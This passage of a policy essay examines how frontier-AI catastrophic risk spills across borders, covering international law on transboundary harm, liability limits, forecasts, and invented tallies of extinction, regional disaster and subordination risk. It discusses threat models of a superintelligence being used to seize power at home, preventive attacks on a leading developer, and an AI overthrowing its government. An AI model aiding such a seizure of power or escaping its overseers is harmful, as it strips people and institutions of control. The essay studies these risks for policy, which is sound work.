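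Stolen tools can do more harm at home than any of these. The National Security Agency, the American electronic spy agency, kept a flaw in Windows secret in order to exploit it. Someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Two months later Russian military hackers used the tool in NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread through the networks of multinational companies. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion. Three American companies, Merck, FedEx and Mondelez, together lost about $1.5 billion, so the American unshared portion was about −250% even if no other American company lost anything. NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

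A thief could copy a model's weights in a similar way. The harm would be smaller if the tool worked only on systems found in one foreign country, but a tool that works on common software can, like a pathogen, spread back to the developer nation from any country it reaches.

### The no-harm rule

The law could also return some of the harm to the developer nation by making it or its companies pay for damage abroad. The legal starting point is the no-harm rule, which requires a state to prevent activities on its territory from seriously damaging other countries. The rule comes from a dispute over fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, that caused damage in Washington State. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held that no state may let anyone use its territory to cause serious injury of this kind in another.

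In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, restated the rule, which requires due diligence. A state must do everything it reasonably can to prevent the harm, but it isn't automatically at fault if the harm happens anyway. It must regulate private companies and enforce the regulations. The court expects more of a state when the possible harm is more likely or more serious, and when the state has more money and expertise. A state also can't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore plausible signs of danger. If the same standard applied to AI, it would demand a great deal of the United States and China.

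But the opinion isn't binding, and it concerns only the environment. In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen points out that states have not agreed how due diligence applies to cyber operations. The experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide to international law in cyberspace, recognised a much weaker duty, which applies only if a state knows about the harm and doesn't require it to monitor its networks. Jensen worries that the climate standard would push governments to intrude on private networks and would restrict their own cyber operations. Both developer nations spy on other countries through computer networks, so they have good reason to resist that standard.

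### The 2001 articles on hazardous activities

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, tried to turn the no-harm rule into a procedure in its *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (full text from the Centre for International Law). Under the articles, a government must require permission for any activity that risks significant harm in another country, and must assess that risk before deciding whether to grant it. If it finds such a risk, it must notify the countries likely to suffer, send them the technical evidence, and wait up to six months for a reply. Those countries can demand consultations. If the talks fail, the government may still go ahead, but it must take their interests into account. The articles cover a low probability of disaster as well as a high probability of lesser harm.

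Under this procedure, the United States would have to send Kenya its risk assessment before it approved a dangerous training run. A six-month wait would use up most of America's eight-month lead over China. The United States could withhold anything vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, which might include most of what an AI company knows about its model. If the two governments still disagreed and could not choose a way to settle the dispute, Kenya could insist on a fact-finding commission, but the United States would only have to consider the findings in good faith.

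The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that the harm must follow from a physical quality of the activity itself, which excludes the effects of monetary or socio-economic policy. The articles would cover a virus leak from an AI-run laboratory, but it's doubtful that they would cover an AI emptying a foreign bank's accounts. If one country outgrew others and left them subordinate, the articles would almost certainly not apply.

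The commentary's test is what a properly informed observer should have known. Experts have been warning about AI for years, so a developer nation could not excuse itself by saying it had underestimated the danger.

The articles have not led to a treaty. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists none, and the UN General Assembly only took note of the articles, according to Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. Pemmaraju, who led the Commission's work on the subject from 1997, describes long disagreements about who should pay. An earlier proposal would have made states liable for harm from activities on their territory, but opponents objected that the activities were lawful. Developing countries also feared being held liable for foreign companies' factories that they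 had no means of checking. They had in mind the gas leak at Bhopal in India, where the American company Union Carbide controlled the plant.

The Bhopal objection to making states pay is weak for frontier AI because the positions are reversed. The government that hosts the company has the experts and the power to inspect, while the poor country abroad can't see what is happening. However, the two states that would have to accept this liability are also the most able to refuse it.

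### A human rights duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that human rights law already requires states to regulate AI. They start from the right to life, which binds every state whether or not it has signed a treaty. Human rights bodies hold that a state must refrain from killing people and must also protect them from threats to life, including natural disasters and dangerous private businesses. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has added that a state can be responsible when activities on its territory cause significant damage to people abroad.

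Druzin and colleagues address the uncertainty about AI with the precautionary principle, which holds that states should not wait for scientific proof before acting when the possible harm is serious and irreversible. They conclude that states must assess the risk of human extinction from AI, then license and supervise the companies that create it. Human rights law does not bind those companies directly, so the duty falls on their governments.

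Some critics object that AI's benefits are certain while its existential dangers are speculative. Druzin and colleagues answer that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. A more serious difficulty is that their precedents mostly concern familiar dangers such as floods and waste dumps. In one, the UN Human Rights Committee considered the threat to Australian islanders from seas rising over the next 10 to 15 years, but did not find that Australia had violated their right to life. Druzin and colleagues also want to require developers to prove that their systems are safe, though they admit that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support.

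Their approach has one practical advantage, since human rights courts and committees already hear complaints. But these bodies have little power over the two developer nations. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights. The United States has ratified it but does not let individuals complain to the treaty's committee, and it has never accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction.

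### Who could sue, and for how much

Suppose American AI caused a disaster in Kenya. If a US government agency had launched the AI as a weapon, blame would be easy to assign. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that a state is responsible for what its own organs do, whether a person or a machine carried out the action. If a private company had caused the disaster, Kenya would have to show that the US government had failed to take reasonable care, because a company's conduct is not automatically the state's.

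Kenya would also have to find a court that could hear its case. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it for disputes in general. Even if Kenya won, it might gain little. In 1986 the court held that the United States owed Nicaragua compensation for supporting armed rebels and mining its harbours. The United States refused to pay and used its Security Council veto, which China also has, to block a resolution calling on it to comply.

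Kenya could instead sue the United States in Kenyan courts, as Missouri sued China in a US court over COVID-19. Sovereign immunity, which shields foreign states from most lawsuits, defeated most of Missouri's claims. But *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit* (Dodge) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge awarded the state more than $24 billion by default because China had hoarded protective equipment. Collecting the money has been harder. *Missouri seeks federal help in pressing China for $25 billion* (WTOP, 2025) reports that Beijing rejects the judgment and that Missouri asked the US State Department for help in pursuing Chinese-owned assets. China then sued in response, according to *Missouri is trying to collect on a $25 billion court judgment* (Hollingsworth, 2025). *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (Transnational Litigation Blog)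 notes that it is still unclear which assets a court would let Missouri seize. Kenya would have fewer American assets within reach and more to fear from retaliation.

The victims might do better to sue the company. Tran shows that even small cases are difficult, because courts must first settle which court has jurisdiction and which country's law applies. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but the claim never went ahead. If a firm in Southeast Asia built a medical chatbot on an American company's open model and the chatbot gave dangerous advice, the local firm would fairly clearly be liable, but it would be unclear whether the American company was too. Even the Australian government got little redress for the Medicare breach.

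No company could pay for a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) treats about $20 billion as a sum that insurers could cover entirely or mostly. That would come to roughly $14,000 for each of the 1.4 million deaths that GovAI's estimates imply for an epidemic, whereas American agencies value a life at $10 million. The nuclear industry has the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American law caps the industry's liability for a radiation accident at the maximum insurance available, which helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the damage.

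A company that can't pay for all the harm also has too little reason to prevent it. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. If the company has only $100 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $1 billion, a tenth of the expected harm. Liability provides no deterrent against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

Tran considers funds that collect money in advance, like those for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries. Victims could get money without proving who was at fault, so such a fund would be far more useful to Kenyans than a lawsuit in California. But Tran asks why taxpayers should underwrite a risk that private companies create, and rivalry between the developer nations makes a worldwide fund unlikely.

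### A seizure of power at home

A coup normally needs many helpers, including soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. A small group with an obedient superintelligence and enough robots might need hardly anyone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that people who want the United States to race for superintelligence are committed to taking this danger seriously, because the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would let its owner overpower other great powers. If so, the company, project leader or security agency in control of it would have an equally decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and everyone else in the country. Whoever controlled it could then end the democracy it was meant to protect, even if the system worked perfectly.

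Racing makes this more likely because it rewards speed and secrecy. A hurried project would have little time for public oversight or for designing an AI that refuses illegal orders, as a soldier should.

The argument is weaker if no single group controls the AI. The United States could have overwhelming power abroad while Congress, the courts and several agencies each held part of the authority over the system at home. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any limits could contain so much power, and none have been tested. The danger would also be smaller if AI improved gradually and many organisations had similar systems. But then other countries would have similar systems too, and the United States would lose its reason to race.

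If a group took over the United States and left other countries alone, Americans would bear all the harm, and the unshared portion would be about −2,300%. But the harm might well spread, because the group would inherit America's military advantage and have no voters or judges to restrain it. People in Canada and Japan therefore have a strong interest in how the United States divides control of its AI.

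### A preventive attack on the leader

States have sometimes gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. In an AI race, a country that had fallen behind might attack the leader's data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman think it might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. It would have to attack before the leader completed its superintelligence, because afterwards it could no longer win.

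Katzke and Futerman identify three situations in which the laggard would probably hold back. It might not understand what superintelligence could do, it might not know how close the leader was, or it might still expect to win the race itself. They don't think the United States can safely rely on any of these. If China didn't understand superintelligence, it would not be racing, so the United States would not need to race either. A large project would be hard to hide because China could monitor its electricity use, supply chains and researchers. And if China still expected to win, the race would be so close that either side would risk losing it by being careful.

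An attack is therefore most likely when the laggard understands the stakes, sees the leader pulling ahead and no longer hopes to catch up. A country that can steal the leader's model has less reason to bomb its data centres, so better security against spies could make an attack more likely.

The laggard would also have to think an attack was worth the risk. Suppose it sees a 60% chance of ending up at the leader's mercy, expects an attack to halve that chance, and considers all-out war equally bad. Attacking is then worth the risk if the chance of starting such a war is below about 43%. If the laggard sees only a 10% chance of ending up at the leader's mercy, that limit falls to about 5%.

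The second case may be closer to how governments think today. Many leaders may not take superintelligence seriously, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They also say it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone would work. But they think leaders might change their minds if they saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly, and they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly fought the country in the lead.

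The developer nation would be the main target, but some of its data centres and suppliers are abroad. If a middle power hosted American data centres to gain influence over the United States, China could aim missiles at those data centres. Taiwan would be in particular danger because of its chip factories.

### What a government is likely to count

Leaving out the risks of war and a coup can change a government's decision to build superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If it considers all these outcomes equally bad, it will build. The decision changes if building also carries two risks with invented probabilities: an 8% chance that a rival's attack starts a ruinous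 war and a 5% chance that someone inside the project seizes power. The chance of avoiding all three dangers is then 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 79%. This puts the total risk of building at about 21%, making it slightly safer to hold back.

Governments will probably anticipate trade and financial losses fairly well, because finance ministries already track exports and bank lending. Governments are worse at anticipating harm from their own tools. The National Security Agency benefited from keeping a Windows flaw secret, while companies such as Merck paid for the damage. Lawsuits from abroad will have little effect on a government's decisions as long as it can ignore the judgments.

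A developer nation is likely to foresee an attack by a rival, because defence ministries exist to consider such dangers. It may still underestimate the risk if it thinks of its own programme as defensive and assumes its rival sees it the same way. It would probably respond first by guarding the data centres and telling fewer people about the project, and that secrecy would make it easier for someone to seize power at home.

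A seizure of power from within is the danger a government is least likely to take into account. The officials who know most about an AI project are also best placed to misuse it, and leaders seldom see themselves as a threat to their country. A leader who hoped to seize power would see the chance to do so as a benefit. Legislators, judges and opposition parties have the most reason to raise the alarm, but they may not know enough about a secret project to do so in time.

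## Estimating how much of the total risk is external

When American agencies write rules for cars or power stations, they sometimes put a price on the damage from each ton of carbon dioxide. That damage falls on every country, so they have to decide whether to count all of it or only the part that falls on the United States. Administrations have chosen differently, and officials estimating the harm from AI would have to make the same choice.

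### Domestic and global carbon costs

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) describes how US estimates have changed. In 2010 a working group of the Obama administration estimated the global damage from each ton emitted in 2030 at $50. The first Trump administration disbanded the group and counted only domestic damage, and a 2019 rule on power stations used between $1 and $8 a ton. The Biden administration returned to counting global damage, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency raised its estimate for 2030 to between $140 and $380.

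Most of these figures can't be compared directly, because they also use different discount rates. A discount rate sets how much less a dollar of damage counts for each year it lies in the future, and most climate damage comes much later. The $1 estimate uses a rate of 7%, the $8 estimate 3%, and the $380 estimate 1.5%. The closest match to the $8 estimate is the global figure of $51, which also uses 3%. The Biden administration adopted it in 2021, and it is listed in Policy Interns' *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2025). The domestic figure is about 16% of the global one, although the price levels and years of emission differ slightly. Leaving out damage to other countries therefore cut the estimate about sixfold, and raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cut it another eightfold.

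The 16% is a share of dollar damages, and the United States produces about a quarter of world output, so in money terms it bears less than its share, and the unshared portion is a little over a third. The two shares have to be in the same units, whether people or dollars. Using the US share of world population, 4.2%, for n instead would give about −280%, because Americans have more dollars to lose than the average person.

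Supporters of the global figure argue that damage abroad can also hurt Americans, and that other countries may cut their emissions if the United States takes their losses into account. Opponents say federal agencies should focus on effects at home, and doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate. The White House budget office's 2003 guidance favoured domestic effects. A 2023 revision recommended global estimates for greenhouse gases, but President Trump restored the 2003 approach in January 2025.

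Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, went further in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. The memo told agencies that they would need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions, and should consider only domestic effects unless the law required more. Clark argued that such values are too uncertain and would mislead the public. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are much less certain than estimates of climate damage, so an official who applied this reasoning to AI would leave out the danger altogether, including the danger to Americans.

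The reciprocity argument is stronger for AI than for carbon because only two countries have to reciprocate. If the United States and China each counted harm to the other's people as well as their own, each would take account of about 21% of humanity, but would still ignore losses in other countries, such as Kenya. For the United States, the discount on a shared outcome would shrink from twenty-fourfold to less than fivefold.

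### Forecasts by severity

A similar estimate for AI needs separate probabilities for extinction and for smaller disasters, because Americans' share of the harm would be very different in each. Many well-known estimates combine the two. People in the industry often quote their p(doom), a personal guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe. Axios notes that some mean extinction, while others include outcomes such as the collapse of civilisation.

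The largest survey of AI researchers has the same problem. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, and 1,321 of them answered a version that asked about human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports their median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. In the paper's own survey of people arriving at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer to nearly the same question was around 50%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so the higher figure is weak evidence about the risk.

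*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) contains the newest forecasts that sort AI disasters by size. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. One question was how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Respondents considered a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The median expert gave these probabilities.

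| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Much smaller disasters seem far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

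The 10% figure for a catastrophe by 2100 includes extinction, so it doesn't show how many of these catastrophes would leave survivors. An older forecasting tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022, collected separate forecasts of catastrophe and extinction. It ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes the tournament's four stages, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of extinction by AI at 3%. Superforecasters put them at about 2.1% and 0.38%.

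The two groups also disagreed about the combined risk from all causes. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. Four months of argument did not resolve the disagreement. But both groups thought that most catastrophes, including those from AI, would leave survivors, so nations could fare very differently.

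### No forecast of subordination

Nobody appears to have published a probability that AI will leave most nations subordinate to one, but several surveys cover related questions. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses that the Council on Foreign Relations collected between April and June 2026. For 2035, 46% of respondents expected frontier AI to remain with two or three actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. Slightly more than half expected the economic gains to go mainly to a few people in the most developed countries.

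Concentrated AI could but need not lead to subordination, since frontier AI is already concentrated and other countries still refuse American demands. The survey is also a poor guide to what people outside North America expect, because 84% of the respondents who said where they lived were in North America and fewer than 1% were in sub-Saharan Africa. Expectations also varied with age. Of respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over.

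In Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026), most of about 450 geopolitics experts expected the United States to lose its position as the dominant power by 2036. A leading country may still be unable to dictate to the others. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 272 AI experts mentioned earlier gave "power centralization" more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical safeguards. But that category covers companies and small groups as well as nations, and it also includes an unfair distribution of benefits. Sytsma's 51% for a hundredfold income gap comes from simulations with assumed inputs, so it isn't a forecast.

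### An illustrative tally

The gap matters because subordination could make up half of the total. The following tally uses invented numbers and treats the United States as the only developer. Extinction counts as 100 units of harm, so one unit is as bad as about 82 million deaths.

| Outcome | Probability | Harm | Expected harm | American harm share | Expected harm to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
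| Extinction | 2% | 100 | 2.00 | 4.2% | 0.0840 |
| Regional disaster | 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 1% | 0.0025 |
| Subordination | 10% | 20 | 2.00 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | | 4.25 | 2.0% | 0.0865 |

The external share is 98%, and the unshared portion is 1 − 2.04/4.2, or about 52%. The average American faces roughly half as much expected harm as the average person in the world. If China were the developer and the harm per person in each outcome were the same, the external share would be 91% and the unshared portion 48%.

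The 2% for extinction lies between the tournament's two forecasts. The regional disaster kills 5% of humanity, too few to count as a catastrophe in either of the institute's exercises. Assigning 20 units to subordination treats it as about a fifth as bad as death for each person outside the United States. Nothing in the forecasts supports the 10%.

The table omits misuse and accidents abroad because they are too small to change it. At $10 million a life, $100 billion of damage is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, or about 0.0001 units. Even a thousand such events, all certain to happen, would add only 0.12 units. These are the harms that governments are most likely to see in the next few years, and they matter a great deal to the countries that suffer them, but they add very little to the total.

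Extinction accounts for 97% of Americans' own expected losses but less than half of the world's expected harm. An American government that considered only its citizens would therefore direct nearly all its safety spending at extinction and have almost no reason to spend anything on regional disasters abroad.

### How the result changes

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

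| Case | Total expected harm | External share | Unshared portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tally | 4.25 | 98.0% | 52% |
| Subordination 2% likely | 2.65 | 96.7% | 22% |
| Harm from subordination is 60 | 8.25 | 99.0% | 75% |
| Extinction 0.5% likely | 2.75 | 99.1% | 80% |
| Extinction 10% likely | 12.25 | 96.6% | 18% |
| Americans bear 6.3% of the regional disaster | 4.25 | 97.7% | 44% |
| Seizure of power at home added | 4.29 | 97.1% | 30% |

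The unshared portion depends most on the assumptions about extinction and subordination. Someone who thinks subordination is unlikely, or extinction is fairly likely, should expect Americans to share most of the danger. The American share of the regional disaster matters less, because the disaster is a small part of the total. Raising that share from 1% to 6.3%, the US share of excess deaths from Covid-19, lowers the unshared portion by only eight percentage points.

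Lower estimates of extinction risk make a larger share of the remaining risk external. Suppose a catastrophe short of extinction kills 20% of humanity and Americans again bear 1% of the harm. Replacing the first two rows of the tally with the tournament experts' forecasts gives a total of 6.8 units, of which 50% is unshared. Using the superforecasters' figures instead lowers the total to about 2.7 units but raises the unshared portion to 83%. If the superforecasters are right, an American government would therefore have less selfish reason to worry about the danger that remains.

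The last row of the table adds a 4% chance of a seizure of power within the United States that harms only Americans. Its harm is set at 1 unit, about a quarter as bad as death for each American. The seizure adds less than 1% to the world's expected harm but 46% to Americans' expected harm. If it were 9.6% likely, the unshared portion would be zero, even with the full 10% chance of subordination.

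A Forecasting Research Institute survey is relevant to the 4%. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. If each of the eight were equally likely to be among the two, the chance for the United States would be about 6%. But this figure includes ordinary democratic decline, which can be slower and easier to reverse than a seizure of power with superintelligence. It also doesn't separate out cases caused by American AI.

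An American government that took this risk seriously might still do little to protect people abroad. Dividing control of the AI at home would make a coup less likely without making other nations any safer from domination.

### Weighting lives by national income

The tally counts every life equally, but governments do not usually value safety that way, and Jones's value of $10 million per life is an American figure.

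If each person's harm is weighted in proportion to their country's average income, the United States has 25% of the world's weighted population instead of 4.2%. The following results use this weighting and assume that the foreign victims have the average income outside the United States.

| Case | External share, lives equal | External share, weighted by income | Unshared portion, lives equal | Unshared portion, weighted by income |
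|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tally | 98.0% | 86.4% | 52% | 45% |
| Subordination 2% likely | 96.7% | 79.6% | 22% | 18% |
| Harm from subordination is 60 | 99.0% | 92.5% | 75% | 70% |
| Seizure of power at home added | 97.1% | 81.2% | 30% | 25% |

Weighting by income lowers the external share by 6 to 17 percentage points but lowers the unshared portion by only 4 to 7. The unshared portion changes less because the weights raise both the American share of the harm and the share that would count as equal.

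These weights make the strong ethical assumption that a loss matters more when it happens to someone in a richer country. One American life counts as much as 7.6 average foreign lives, or more than 100 Malawian lives. The same weights apply to freedom, so subordinating a Malawian would count as less than a hundredth as bad as subordinating an American. If the regional disaster killed the same number of people but their incomes were a tenth of the world average, its harm would fall from 5 units to about 0.8.

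Valuing lives by income has a reasonable use within one country. Money spent on safety can't be spent on food, schools or other needs, and a poor country that spent as much per life as America does would soon run out. But while a Malawian's smaller budget limits what they can pay for safety, it is no evidence that their death is a smaller loss. Equal weights are therefore better for estimating how much harm a developer does to others, while income weights are more useful for predicting what an official cost-benefit analysis would count.

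### If the developer counts dominance as a gain

In the tally, subordination neither harms nor benefits Americans. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the winner's gains include supremacy.

Suppose dominance would benefit every American a tenth as much as death would harm them. A 10% chance of dominance would then give an expected gain of 0.042 units, nearly half of Americans' expected loss of 0.0865 units. Subtracting the gain from that loss, while keeping the world's expected harm at 4.25 units, raises the unshared portion from 52% to 75%.

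The external share of the risk would reach 100% if each American gained about 21% of the value of a life from dominance. The United States would then expect to break even across all three outcomes, including extinction. By coincidence, each foreigner loses almost exactly the same amount from subordination in the tally. If the American gain were larger, the United States would expect to benefit overall, and better evidence that superintelligence would give its owner power over everyone else would make the country keener to build it.

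An impartial planner would also count what Americans gain from American dominance, but about 23 people live outside the United States for every American. If each American gained as much as each person elsewhere lost, the total loss would be about 23 times the total gain.

Perhaps few Americans value dominance that highly. Many of the benefits they hope for from AI, such as cures and cheaper goods, don't require other nations to be subordinate. Hadshar also warns in *Extreme power concentration* that a few people might end up controlling the most powerful AI. The officials or executives in control might then count dominance as a large gain for the nation while most of its citizens gained nothing.

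### The view that developers bear the risk they create

Matthew Barnett argues that AI poses no serious problem of external harm. He was commenting on Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, which proposes postponing AGI until people are confident it is safe. Barnett says developers can't dump the risk of extinction on outsiders as a factory dumps waste into a river, because an AI that destroyed the world would kill its own engineers and investors. He adds that the main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would be widely shared. On this view, each company weighs roughly the same costs and benefits that society would, and companies move at different speeds because they disagree about the facts.

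Barnett is right that extinction would spare nobody, but with subordination included in the tally, extinction accounts for 47% of the expected harm. Most of the rest falls on outsiders, in much the way that Barnett says it can't. Without subordination, the unshared portion would be only about 8%, all of it from the regional disaster. The unshared portion would stay below 10% only if subordination were no more than about 0.2% likely. Barnett's comment deals only with existential risk, so it gives no reason to think that subordination is so unlikely.

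The expert survey also gives some reason to doubt that those who create AI's risks also bear them. MIT reports that the 272 experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to these risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. This division exists within countries as well as between them, since the American public is exposed too.

Governments may not be cautious even about extinction, which would harm every nation equally. Carl Shulman, Thornley's co-author, points out in the same discussion that the American and Chinese governments could each stop their own companies from carelessly building an AI that might overthrow the government. But a government would have to be much more convinced of the danger to do this while a foreign rival continued.

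We can use the tally to estimate that pressure. Suppose that if the United States held back, China would build superintelligence with the same risks, including a 10% chance of leaving everyone else subordinate. For an American, subordination is about a fifth as bad as death, so a 10% chance of it is equivalent to a 2.1% chance of dying. A selfish United States would therefore accept up to 2.1 percentage points of extra extinction risk to ensure that it won, even though its own people would share that risk in full. If it accepted that much, the chance of extinction would rise from 2% to about 4%, and the world's expected harm would rise from about 4 units to more than 6.
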